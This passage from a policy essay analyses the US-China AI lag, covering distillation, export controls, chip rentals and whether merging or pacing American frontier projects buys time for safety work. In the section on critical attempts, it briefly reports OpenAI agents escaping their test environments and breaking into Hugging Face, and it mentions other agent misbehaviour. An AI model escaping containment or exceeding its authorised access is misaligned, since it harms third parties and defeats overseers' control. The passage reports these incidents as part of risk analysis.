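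The number of exchanges doesn't track the quality of the models either. Anthropic attributes nearly 90 times as many to MiniMax as to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax's M3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro tied on Artificial Analysis's index in June 2026. Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model for most of the year, made about an eighth as many as Alibaba. Anthropic dates Alibaba's exchanges from April 22 to June 5, 2026, so they can't have helped Qwen 3.6 Max, which Alibaba previewed two days before they began. They could have helped Qwen3.8 Max in July. This comparison is weak evidence against the agencies, since Anthropic sees only its own traffic and DeepSeek may have drawn mostly on OpenAI.

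The timing is harder to reconcile with the claim that distillation drove Chinese progress. The lag had already fallen steeply by September 2024, before the campaigns in the advisory began, and it grew during 2025, while they were allegedly under way. SCSP's chart of Epoch AI's scores shows the same pattern, with a gap of about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November, though SCSP cautions that "convergence does not establish causation". Earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed, and slow American progress explains some of the 2024 convergence. Still, a lab that depended on distillation should have fallen behind without it, and the Chinese labs did most of their catching up before the campaigns began.

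The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *On Kimi K3* that a company would distill on a large scale even if it helped only a little, because distillation costs so little. Thezvi has no doubt that Moonshot did it.

### Half the lag, or very little?

Anthropic has made the only public estimate, in months, of how much distillation has narrowed the American lead. On July 15, 2026, the day before Moonshot announced K3, Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security policy, told the Aspen Security Forum that the lead averaged six to nine months and could have been "a year to 18 months" without distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). He added that virtually all of China's leading labs were distilling American models. On his figures, distillation has halved the lead, but he gave no calculation, and Anthropic was lobbying for tighter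 export controls at the time.

The rate at which compute requirements fall provides a rough check. If they fall sixfold a year, that alone would explain a lag of four and a half to eight months, close to the one Chhabra describes. If they fall only threefold, the same calculation for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute gives a lag of roughly eight and a half to eleven and a half months, so distillation or something else would have to explain two or three months. Neither rate gives a lag of 12 to 18 months. The rate is uncertain enough that Chhabra could still be right, but only if Chinese labs were unusually slow at everything except copying.

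The fullest argument on the other side comes from beren, a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that also distills. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), he argues that Chinese labs use another model's outputs mostly to get their own model started. The large gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. In that stage the model learns from its own attempts, and training on another model's attempts would make it worse because they aren't what it would have produced. Labs are held back by problems each has to solve itself, which are building varied practice environments that a model can't cheat and engineering the training to cope with noisy grading and slow attempts.

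DeepSeek had already shown with an experimental version of R1 that a model could learn to reason without seeing worked examples, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off Chinese labs' access to their models completely, beren expects the Chinese labs to pay human experts to write out solutions, as American labs do. He sees the American labs as distilling from people, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, while the Chinese labs distill from the American models because it is far cheaper.

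This argument is more persuasive about whether Chinese labs depend on American models than about how much compute those models save them. beren concedes that starting without a teacher wastes some compute, which Chinese labs are short of. The R1 experiment used mathematics and similar problems, where a fair share of early attempts succeed. On a software project that takes hours, a model without a teacher may never succeed, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to strengthen. 祁 thinks a teacher's records are most valuable for this kind of work. The practice environments may not be wholly homegrown either, since tilmanr and Schaeffer count purchased ones as US-derived.

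According to thezvi, distillation from Claude explains some of K3's progress, but far from all of it. He cites AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind, and puts the finished model four to six months behind. The later training stages therefore closed two to four months of that gap. Distillation helps most in those stages, so two to four months is a fair upper guess at its contribution. The rest of the gain came from Moonshot's own work and from techniques it learned by studying American models. The guess is too low if Moonshot also used Claude's outputs in pretraining, since beren says such data is especially effective when used early.

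Soon after K3 came out, Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, made a rough breakdown of how much each source contributed to the model. It is the only published attempt of its kind, and it is shaky. *America First*, an essay in the newsletter mtslive, reproduces the breakdown, but the writer isn't sure how confident Leech himself would be in the numbers. The essay suggests that if Leech was about right, slowing American models would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but it calls the whole argument speculation without much empirical grounding. The writer would like someone to track what proportion of the ability of every model released outside the United States comes from public American models.

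The people who study the lag most closely haven't settled how much of the Chinese labs' progress came from American models. In the September podcast *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, discussed whether distillation explains the gap. Lambert's main takeaway from the whole conversation was how uncertain they both were about where AI is heading.

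### Cutting off the teacher

The most direct evidence would be how much Chinese labs progress after American companies close off access, which the companies have started to do. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was shutting down "on the order of millions of accounts per week", and in September Anthropic took further steps to keep outsiders from collecting Claude's reasoning. Yet by Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, was closer to the frontier at release than K3 had been.

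That seems to count against the idea that Moonshot depended on Claude, but K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and Moonshot could have used material it had already collected. Access also wasn't fully closed if Anthropic was still shutting down millions of accounts a week. By early December K3.1 Pro had fallen to 12th on Artificial Analysis's index. 祁 suspects that the crackdown is one reason Chinese labs are struggling to keep up, but acknowledges that nobody can yet say how much distillation contributed. The harder tests and the new American releases are enough to explain the lower rank without the crackdown.

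A better test would be a model that a Chinese lab trains from scratch after the crackdown, such as Moonshot's planned K4. Two things will make the result hard to interpret. The November rule on renting chips abroad took effect at about the same time as the crackdown, so either could explain a disappointing K4. Chinese labs also no longer need an American model as a teacher. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, expects developers to rely increasingly on strong open-weight models as teachers, partly because they are easier to modify. A model distilled from GLM or DeepSeek may acquire American models' abilities indirectly, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

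### Tasks on which the teacher won't help

American models refuse many requests about hacking and biology, so a model trained mainly on their outputs should be weak in those areas. K3's poor hacking results fit this, and a tester thezvi quotes had repeatedly seen the same weakness in open-weight models. But the tester thought weaker reasoning was the more likely cause, and GLM-5.3's quick gains from reinforcement learning fit beren's account better.

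K3's results in biology suggest that it relied less on American models. It beat Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 on GeneBench-Pro, an OpenAI test of judgment in computational biology, while Claude Fable 5 refused most of the questions. In thezvi's opinion, K3 probably learned more from Fable than from any other Claude model, but it could have learned little from Fable about questions Fable refused to answer. Fable had also been public for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3. This is only one benchmark, and K3 may have learned from Opus and GPT-5.5, which did answer, and then improved. More tests like this, on subjects where every leading American model refuses to answer, would be better evidence than further counts of fraudulent accounts.

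### Leading on something new

The White House memo claims that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied the next day that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always held, citing GLM-5.1's hacking ability. Kimi K3's win in Arena's front-end coding tests is a later example. Moonshot says in its launch post for K3 that two changes to the network's design, along with better training, made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability.

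A Chinese model that outscores an American model on a test may still have been distilled from it, because a model can learn from several teachers and then improve through further training. Being first to a new kind of ability would be much stronger evidence against distillation. OpenAI was first with reasoning models, and DeepSeek followed within months. No Chinese lab has yet been first with a general ability of that importance. But a lab that only read American papers or tried American products, and never trained on Claude's outputs, would have the same record.

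## Did the export controls cause the lag, and will they widen it?

The export controls almost certainly slowed Chinese labs, but they didn't create the lag, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how many months they added. By a rough calculation, each halving of a lab's compute adds three to five months to its lag. Until November 2026, Chinese labs could make up part of the shortage by renting chips abroad. The US government then restricted the rentals, just as OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to copy, and people familiar with the Chinese companies expect long delays. If those delays happen and no other Chinese lab steps in, the lag could reach nine or ten months in 2027.

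### The missing comparison

Every Chinese lab faced the same controls, so there is no comparison group. Comparing the years before and after the controls doesn't work either, because the American lead predates them. OpenAI had trained the model behind ChatGPT before the October 2022 rule. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that some experts at the time put American technology three years or more ahead. On that estimate, the lead shrank from at least three years to 14 months by May 2024 and to a few months by early 2025, with the controls in force throughout. Either the controls did little, or the lead would have shrunk even faster without them.

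The effect of any one rule is also hard to see, because labs keep training on chips they bought earlier. By the time a rule could affect a flagship model, the US government had often changed it.

By the formula for a follower's expected lag, log n / log k, controls that leave a lab with 1/m of the compute it would otherwise have had add log m / log k years to its lag. With compute requirements falling sixfold a year, halving a lab's compute adds 4.6 months. If the lab's compute also grows 2.2-fold a year, as DeepSeek's flagship training runs did, halving it adds 3.2 months. To explain the whole seven-month average lag, the controls would have had to cut Chinese labs to between a third and a fifth of the compute they would otherwise have had. The controls may not have cut that much, because the labs were also short of money and would have trailed American companies anyway.

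H20 sales give a low estimate of the controls' effect on the lag. Chinese firms spent almost $18 billion on H20s, which could together do as much arithmetic as about 220,000 H100s. At $30,000 each, the same money would have bought 600,000 H100s. The difference of 380,000 H100s is about a fifth of the compute China had at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, and by the formula it corresponds to a little over a month of lag. Chinese firms would probably have spent more if Nvidia could have sold them better chips, so the full effect is likely to be larger.

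### The case that the controls held China back

DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT on the iPhone a week after R1 came out, and the model led many people to reconsider where China stood, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Within days, Amodei published the best-known defense of the controls, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that R1 did not show the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had never been very short of chips. Press reports said it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, worth roughly $1 billion, and he guessed that the major American companies had only two or three times as many. He therefore doubted that scarcity was the main reason for DeepSeek's clever engineering, and credited its talented engineers.

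He also thought the mixture of chips showed that the controls were working. The H20s were still legal, DeepSeek had probably bought the H800s before the ban, and any H100s must have been smuggled. He wrote that if the controls had been useless, DeepSeek would have owned only H100s. But V3 and R1 were trained on H800s, so they are evidence only about the loosest version of the controls.

Amodei thought the real test of the controls was still to come. He expected that building AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, probably in 2026 or 2027. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but not $100 billion. If China could not get millions of chips, he thought, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a while. He expected the gap in chips to widen greatly with the next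 generation of data centers.

That prediction has held up, since the cluster reported for Kimi K3 was only about 3 percent as large as xAI's stock of chips half a year earlier. But the lag shrank in 2026 even though the difference in compute stayed enormous. One reason may be that a follower can use many of the discoveries that the leaders make with their extra research chips.

A reader on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection under *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The reader wrote that, by default, China and several other countries could steal the first powerful AI models almost immediately. The reader charitably interpreted Amodei as meaning that a thief would still lack the chips to run a stolen model at scale. On that interpretation, the controls matter more for running powerful AI than for training it, and a lag between model releases would not measure their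 effect.

Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek, so testimony from DeepSeek carries more weight. In July 2024 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. He may have wanted Beijing to hear this, but he had little reason to make American policy look effective. DeepSeek's later failure to train R2 on Huawei's chips supports his claim. That failure is the closest thing to an experiment on what a leading Chinese lab would lose without any American chips, but it is a single case from 2025, and Huawei's software has had time to improve since.

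Supporters of the controls usually attribute the short lag to leaks. Researchers at CNAS, the think tank that estimated the scale of smuggling, want stricter enforcement. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), said that China was keeping its lag to six to eight months by "exploiting every avenue available", while becoming more reliant on American technology. K3 is too large for an ordinary computer, so anyone who uses it needs cloud chips, almost all of which are American designs.

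This argument can fit any lag, because a long one would mean the controls worked and a short one would mean they leaked. McGuire did make a testable claim, that cutting off American compute was the best way to keep China from benefiting from copied capabilities. The November 2026 rule is a partial attempt to cut off that compute.

### The case that they failed or backfired

In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* suggested that the controls might be accelerating Chinese progress. Chinese engineers were finding ways to do more with fewer chips, and American companies were losing sales for little gain in US leadership. That June, the state-run China Daily quoted industry insiders who found it ironic that American restrictions were "catalyzing" China's advances.

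Chip scarcity led to some inventions, such as DeepSeek's way around the H800's slow interconnect. Most of the other compute savings would have appealed to any lab that pays for its chips. Chinese labs also publish their methods, so American labs can apply them to far more chips.

The export controls sped China up only if the inventions they prompted helped Chinese labs more than the withheld chips would have. That could happen if having plenty of chips makes engineers careless. Grok 4's inefficient training run is some evidence that it does, but OpenAI also had plenty of chips and trained gpt-oss-120b about as efficiently as DeepSeek trained R1. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts think Chinese firms may be trading some performance for efficiency, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). If so, efficiency has made up for part of the chip shortage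 but has not turned it into an advantage.

The argument about Huawei is more convincing over the long run. Jensen Huang of Nvidia warned in 2025 that the restrictions would help China's chip industry grow, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia have to buy at home. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, agreed that the ban wouldn't stop China, telling the People's Daily that the country's energy supply, telecom networks and knowledge of particular industries would matter as much as chips (Caixin Global, *Huawei founder says US chip ban won't hold China back*, 2025). Lim (2025), in *China can shrug off U.S. tech controls*, adds open-source design and advanced chip packaging to these reasons. Huang and Ren were both defending their companies' interests, since Huang wanted to sell to China and Ren wanted customers to trust Huawei's chips.

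Huawei has grown, but it still makes only a small fraction of what Nvidia does, and the export controls on memory limit its output most. Washington is only partly responsible for the protected market for Chinese chips. Beijing kept steering buyers to domestic chips after the Trump administration allowed H20 sales again, and it had set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the AI controls. Lifting the controls in 2025 would probably not have given Nvidia its Chinese market back.

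Protecting Huawei can even lengthen the lag for a time. A lab that has to train on weaker chips with immature software loses months, as DeepSeek did. China benefits later, if Huawei's chips become good enough that American controls no longer matter. Based on Epoch AI's production estimates, that is still years away.

The controls probably delayed Chinese labs by a few months, and leaks and rented chips hid part of the effect. The controls did not keep the labs years behind, and there is little sign that they made the labs faster.

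### Moonshot's forecast

On November 26, 2026, a week after the rule on rented chips took effect, Reuters published the first estimate from inside the Chinese industry of how much losing that compute would delay new models. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026), which draws on the same Reuters story, reports that Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027 and that Moonshot's suppliers in China can't replace the lost compute.

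Moonshot is unusually exposed to the export controls because it trains on rented chips and looks for them abroad first. It has increased its efforts to rent in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Renting in Europe may not help much, because the new license requirement covers data centers anywhere outside the United States, according to *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026). Nvidia has also asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a Financial Times report that 陳 cites.

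The clampdown on distillation is slowing the labs too. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November and missed the date. One person familiar with the company told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, and that the rental rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Because the safeguards affected Z.ai before the rental rule did, the missed November date is mostly evidence of their effect, but the cause of any further delay will be harder to identify. Moonshot has switched to distilling models from Google and Meta, whose latest releases made them attractive substitutes.

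These details all come from anonymous insiders, and companies facing a new rule have reasons to exaggerate its effect, to lobby against it or to excuse a late product. Moonshot's forecast also assumes it will lose all overseas compute, but some data centers may still get licenses. Still, a lab that expects to work at half its former speed without rented chips must have relied on them heavily. That supports the view that the lag stayed short under the earlier controls partly because they didn't block chip rentals.

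### Will the lag reach nine months?

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, forecasts that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is also pessimistic. Readers can check Ahmed's forecast against Raschka's daily count for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which started at 64 days on November 4 and keeps rising until a better Chinese model comes out.

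| Date of the next Chinese model to beat K3.1 Pro | Lag on the day before, about |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | 4 months |
| End of March 2027, if GLM-5.5 does it | 7 months |
| Start of July 2027, if only Kimi K4 does it | 10 months |

The lag would pass nine months at the start of June. Nine months is therefore a plausible peak if K4 slips to the middle of 2027 and every other Chinese lab disappoints, but it is a poor forecast of the average lag. If a lab releases models every 12 months instead of every six, and each is as close to the frontier as before, the average lag rises by about three months.

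Other labs may well get there first. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three frontier companies with a "rotating cast of dozens" in China. This holds at the top of the list, where the best Chinese model has come from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in turn. Having many labs protects China well against one company's bad year but less well against a rule that applies to all of them, although the rule doesn't hurt them equally. Z.ai has partly switched on its own data center, which uses Chinese chips, and Alibaba has a cloud business and far more money than the start-ups.

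Labs can also improve a model they already have. Between its major releases in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, Moonshot released K2 Thinking, K2.6 and K3.1 Pro, each of which improved on the model before it through further training. Z.ai filled the gap left by GLM-5.5 in the same way. GLM-5.4, released on November 23, builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and the company says a new design lets it match models three or four times that size. Further training takes less compute than training a new base model, though the gains from any one base eventually shrink.

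More chips could shorten the lag again. If Beijing let in the H200s reported to be in Hong Kong, the formula suggests the lag would shrink by one to two months. Chinese-made chips would help more slowly, because Huawei's production depends on a shrinking stock of foreign memory. If Washington enforces the new rule strictly, neither source looks likely to make up for the loss of rented chips in 2027.

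### When the leaders use AI to build AI

AI that speeds up AI research may matter more than any of these rules. Models now write much of the code in leading labs, run experiments and analyze the results, so a better model can help its developer build the next one sooner. In November 2026, METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data and staff, estimated that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as before, 祁 reports. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from Anthropic's own use of AI, though it couldn't exclude other causes, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

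If the American frontier speeds up, the effect on the lag depends on how much Chinese labs speed up too. The table assumes that a Chinese lab starts five months behind, that the American leader moves to 1.9 times its old pace, and that both progress steadily at the stated speeds.

| Chinese lab's pace, relative to the old pace | Lag after one year | Lag after two years | Gap after one year, in months of progress at the old pace |
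|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no speed-up) | 8 months | 14 months | 16 |
| 1.45 (half the speed-up) | 5.5 months | 8 months | 10 |
| 1 for five months, then 1.9 | 5 months | 5 months | 9.5 |
| 1.9 (the full speed-up at once) | 2.6 months | 2.6 months | 5 |

In the third row, the Chinese lab gets the same boost as the leader, but only once its models are as good as the leader's were when the leader got it. The lab stays five months behind, but the leader now makes nearly twice as much progress in five months, so the capability gap nearly doubles. In the last row, the lab progresses at the same rate as the leader, so the capability gap stays the same while the lag in months shrinks.

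Through the summer of 2026, the evidence best matched the last row. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking was about five points behind the best American model in November 2025. Kimi K3 was about four and a half points behind Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, nine months into the acceleration METR describes, and its lag was about two months shorter than K2 Thinking's. K3's score is preliminary, and METR's estimate covers only one American company. But if AI-assisted research had already begun to leave Chinese labs behind, the gap in points should have grown.

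The lag may have started to grow since. K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). The fall means that more American companies were releasing strong models faster than Chinese labs could answer them, though it doesn't lengthen K3's own lag. 祁 worries that American labs are closing off the outputs that Chinese labs learn from while using the same models internally to speed up their own research. He expects that this combination could turn a fairly stable delay into a lasting difference in speed, but says there isn't yet enough evidence that it has.

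The main counter-argument is that Chinese labs also have capable agents, and that GLM-5.3 and K3 are close to the American leaders at some of the coding that speeds up research. Chinese engineers can also use American models for some work when they can get access. If agent quality is what matters, Chinese labs should get most of the speed-up a few months late, as in the third row.

The number of agents a lab can run also matters, and the compute shortage limits it, because every agent and every experiment it proposes uses chips. An American lab can use its newest model for research months before releasing it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and run many copies at once. Moonshot has to divide somewhat more than 20,000 chips among agents, experiments, customers and the training of K4.

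## What does the lag mean for merging American and allied frontier AI projects?

If American and allied developers merged, the merged project would have time to be careful only until a Chinese lab caught up with it. Going by the record to December 2026, catching up would take a few months. It could take closer to a year if the project kept its strongest models to itself and Chinese labs had to make the remaining progress on their own.

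### From the lag to critical attempts

The argument for consolidation, and the limit on it, goes in four steps:

1. Several American companies are at or near the frontier, so several of them may soon make a critical attempt, running for the first time a system that could cause a catastrophe. Each knows that the others are close, which is a reason to cut testing short.
2. A merger replaces those attempts with one and removes the closest rivals.
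3. A Chinese developer outside the merger reaches the same capability one lag later and makes its own attempt.
4. The merged project can therefore delay by up to one lag and still go first. If it waits longer, a developer it doesn't control makes the first attempt.

Going first has some value because the project may learn things that make the Chinese attempt safer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a well-built system could also help defend against a badly built one.

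As an invented example of how much each step matters, suppose five American companies and one Chinese company would each make one critical attempt, and each attempt has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

| Arrangement | Attempts | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | Six at 10% | 47% |
| The American companies merge | Two at 10% | 19% |
| The merged project also uses the lag to halve its own risk | One at 5%, one at 10% | 14.5% |
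| What it learns halves the Chinese risk too | Two at 5% | 10% |
| China joins, and there is one careful attempt | One at 5% | 5% |

Most of the drop in risk comes from the merger itself, before anyone uses any of the lag, but only if the attempts fail independently. If every lab trains its models in much the same way and the method has a hidden flaw, either all the attempts fail or none does. The risk is then 10 percent whether there are six attempts or two, and only taking time to find the flaw reduces it.

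Events in 2026 suggest that the labs share at least some flaws. Over the summer, OpenAI agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, the platform where developers share models. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at his own company. The more flaws the labs share, the less a merger alone would help and the more the length of the lag matters.

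Four Chinese companies released flagship models within 17 days in April 2026, so there may be three or four attempts at frontier AI outside a merged American and allied project.

Most of the people now arguing about the lag propose *pacing* rather than merging companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when a country, or the world, develops AIs above a given capability. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

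Merging the projects reduces both the rush and the number of separate attempts to build frontier AI, while pacing reduces only the rush. A Chinese lab outside the arrangement limits merging and pacing in the same way, so the arguments about pacing also apply to merging.

### Are a few months worth anything?

On the pessimistic reading, the lag would give a merged project too little time for safety work. Amodei believes that an extra year or two to advance alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. By Raschka's count, the best downloadable Chinese model was 93 days behind on December 3, so a merged project that used its whole lead for caution would get about three months.

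If the lag is a year shorter than the time a merged American and allied project needs to prepare, the project would have to make its attempt half-prepared or let a Chinese lab go first. On this reading, a merger without China would end competition among the American and allied projects but not with Chinese labs, and only an agreement that binds Chinese labs can provide the extra year.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026, describes a verified deal between the United States and China to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems improve AI faster than people can keep up. In the scenario, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives in 2040 instead of in the next few years, after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Even with that delay, only 8 percent of Americans would be in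 paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo.

Under the plan, called Plan A, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the frontier, which is close to the opposite of consolidation. An earlier scenario by the same authors, *AI 2027*, predicted that the race would end in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A single American project might lower the risk of extinction, but it would put more power in fewer hands and, without a deal, would gain only months.

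A deal has to overcome distrust and let each side check that the other is complying. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", and he stresses that compliance is hard to verify. By November the United States and China had set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it does not limit what either country builds.

The short lag may make an agreement to stop slightly easier. A country four months behind gives up much less by stopping when its rival does than a country two years behind, which would be locking itself into second place. The short lag also makes the deal less attractive to US officials, who would be giving up the chance to pull further ahead.

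The pessimists are right that a lag of months can't provide the year or two that Amodei wants. But merging projects would still reduce the number of attempts, and so the chances to fail, unless almost all of the danger comes from flaws that every lab shares.

### Spending a lead, and lengthening it

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei was already imagining the United States being two years ahead and spending perhaps six months of that lead on making sure its own systems were safe. He wanted export controls to create the lead, but admitted that the approach might be futile.

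Using a quarter of the lead made sense when the lead was two years. With a lead of three to six months, a quarter is three to six weeks, which is enough for another round of testing but hardly for new research. The optimistic reading therefore depends mostly on whether the United States can lengthen its lead.

Anthropic argues that the United States can keep its lead over China. Chhabra (2025) told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor under American control that could let China close the gap. In a later paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic described keeping the lead as largely a matter of not wasting an existing advantage in compute.

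Allies matter more for limiting China's access to chips than for reducing the number of attempts to build frontier AI. mtslive points out that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, so bringing allied developers into a merger removes few attempts. But Japan and the Netherlands make chipmaking tools, TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and Chinese companies have looked for chips to rent in Southeast Asia and Europe.

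The lag is hard to lengthen by much. If compute requirements fall sixfold a year, the formula for a follower's expected lag implies that turning a four-month lag into the two years Amodei imagined would require cutting Chinese labs' compute about twentyfold. The November rule on rented chips is much milder. Even the forecasts of a longer lag in 2027 put it at nine or ten months, and only temporarily.

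Critics such as Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, also think that slowing down for safety would give China the lead. In November 2025, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of an earlier and weaker set of safety measures in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The bills then under discussion would have made the largest companies publish safety policies, test whether their models could help attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He guessed that the testing might cost a company $25 million, about a thousandth of the cost of training a future flagship model. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the total to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the next round of rules.

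On Alexander's figures, the rules he had in mind would shrink a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, which by the formula shortens the lead by about four days. He also quotes projections from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that selling Nvidia's advanced chips to China could cut the American advantage to about twofold. Going from tenfold to twofold would shorten the lead by nearly 11 months on the same formula, so chip policy matters far more than those rules.

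The essay also equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, but evaluators measured much shorter lags in 2026. The essay's conclusion still holds, because four days is a small part of three months too.

Alexander wrote that rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially might come once China has solved its chip shortage, perhaps in the 2030s. But Lifland and colleagues published their proposals about nine months later, while the shortage continued. One of their options would make each company spend at least 70 percent of its compute on serving customers and 25 percent on safety work that it has to publish, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else, including making models more capable.

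In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States still has room to slow down, because having about nine times China's compute matters much more than a research lead of a few months. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. An American lab could therefore match a Chinese lab's research speed with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

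The compute figures support a merger. If China put half of its compute into research, a single American project could match that amount and leave the United States with 17 times as much compute as China for running AI systems. Separate companies would each have to match China's research compute.

Parrack also thinks pacing might cause no delay. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and the company notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. If care prevents accidents like these, it makes up for some of the time it takes.

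Matching a rival's research speed doesn't preserve a lead if the rival also learns from what the leader publishes and sells. A large advantage in running AI systems helps with defense and the economy, but it doesn't stop a Chinese lab from making a critical attempt, which might take only a small part of the lab's chips.

### Does the follower slow down when the leader does?

The readings so far rest on the assumption that Chinese labs will keep their pace whatever the Americans do. If much of that pace comes from American models, slowing the American frontier would slow the Chinese one too. Lifland and colleagues count this as a reason for the US to slow its own AI development, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and weaker algorithms and models to steal.

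mtslive notices a tension here. People who say that Chinese labs copy American models often also say that China would overtake the United States if American labs slowed down. A lab that depends on copying can keep up with the leader but can't easily pass it, so a "capability race" may be the wrong picture. In that case the United States could pace AI progress everywhere without a treaty.

The "Domestic-first Plan A" is the version of the AI 2040 plan in which American companies pace themselves because no deal with China is available. Its attraction is that it doesn't need Beijing's consent. Lifland and colleagues think the government could require pacing right away with little setup, though preparation would make it work better and cost less. They recommend expanding it into an international arrangement as early as possible.

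tilmanr and Schaeffer think the plan depends on whether China could catch up during the slowdown. They therefore think it is more useful to ask how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down than how many months behind Chinese models are, which they consider the wrong question. To help estimate that change, they divide Chinese capability into homegrown and US-derived parts. The homegrown part would keep growing during an American slowdown.

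A pause at the American frontier would reduce only some of what Chinese labs gain from the US. Distillation and the help that Chinese engineers get from American models would yield less as those models stopped improving. But smuggled chips and practice environments that Chinese labs have already bought would work just as well as before, and limiting those sources would take enforcement.

The 14 months after GPT-4 came out are the one rough test of what happens when the leader stalls. The best American result barely rose in that time, and Chinese labs kept improving until DeepSeek-V2 matched it.

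GPT-4 was on sale the whole time, so Chinese developers could study it and train on its answers. Because released models stay available when the leader pauses, a follower should slow down mainly after it has caught up with the best model available to it. The episode is old, and Chinese labs were much further behind then, so it can't settle how they would behave now, but it is evidence against the idea that they would stall as soon as the Americans did.

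### How long could a paused leader wait?

Suppose the merged project stops when it is L months ahead of the best Chinese lab. With nothing new to copy, that lab advances at a fraction g of its usual pace and reaches the project's level after L/g months.

If the lag is four months and the Chinese lab keeps its pace (g = 1), the wait is four months. If the lag is eight months and the lab slows to half its pace (g = 0.5), the wait is 16 months. The table gives other combinations.

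| Lag when the leader pauses | g = 1 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 17 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 23 months |

The evidence constrains L fairly well. The best public Chinese model was probably three to six months behind in December 2026. There is much less evidence about g. Tadepalli's model of research gives a g of about 0.35 for a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute and nothing to copy. Parrack's estimate that the American lab works 1.9 times as fast implies a g of about 0.53. Both figures are calculated from compute, and nobody has yet observed a leading Chinese lab working without new American models to learn from.

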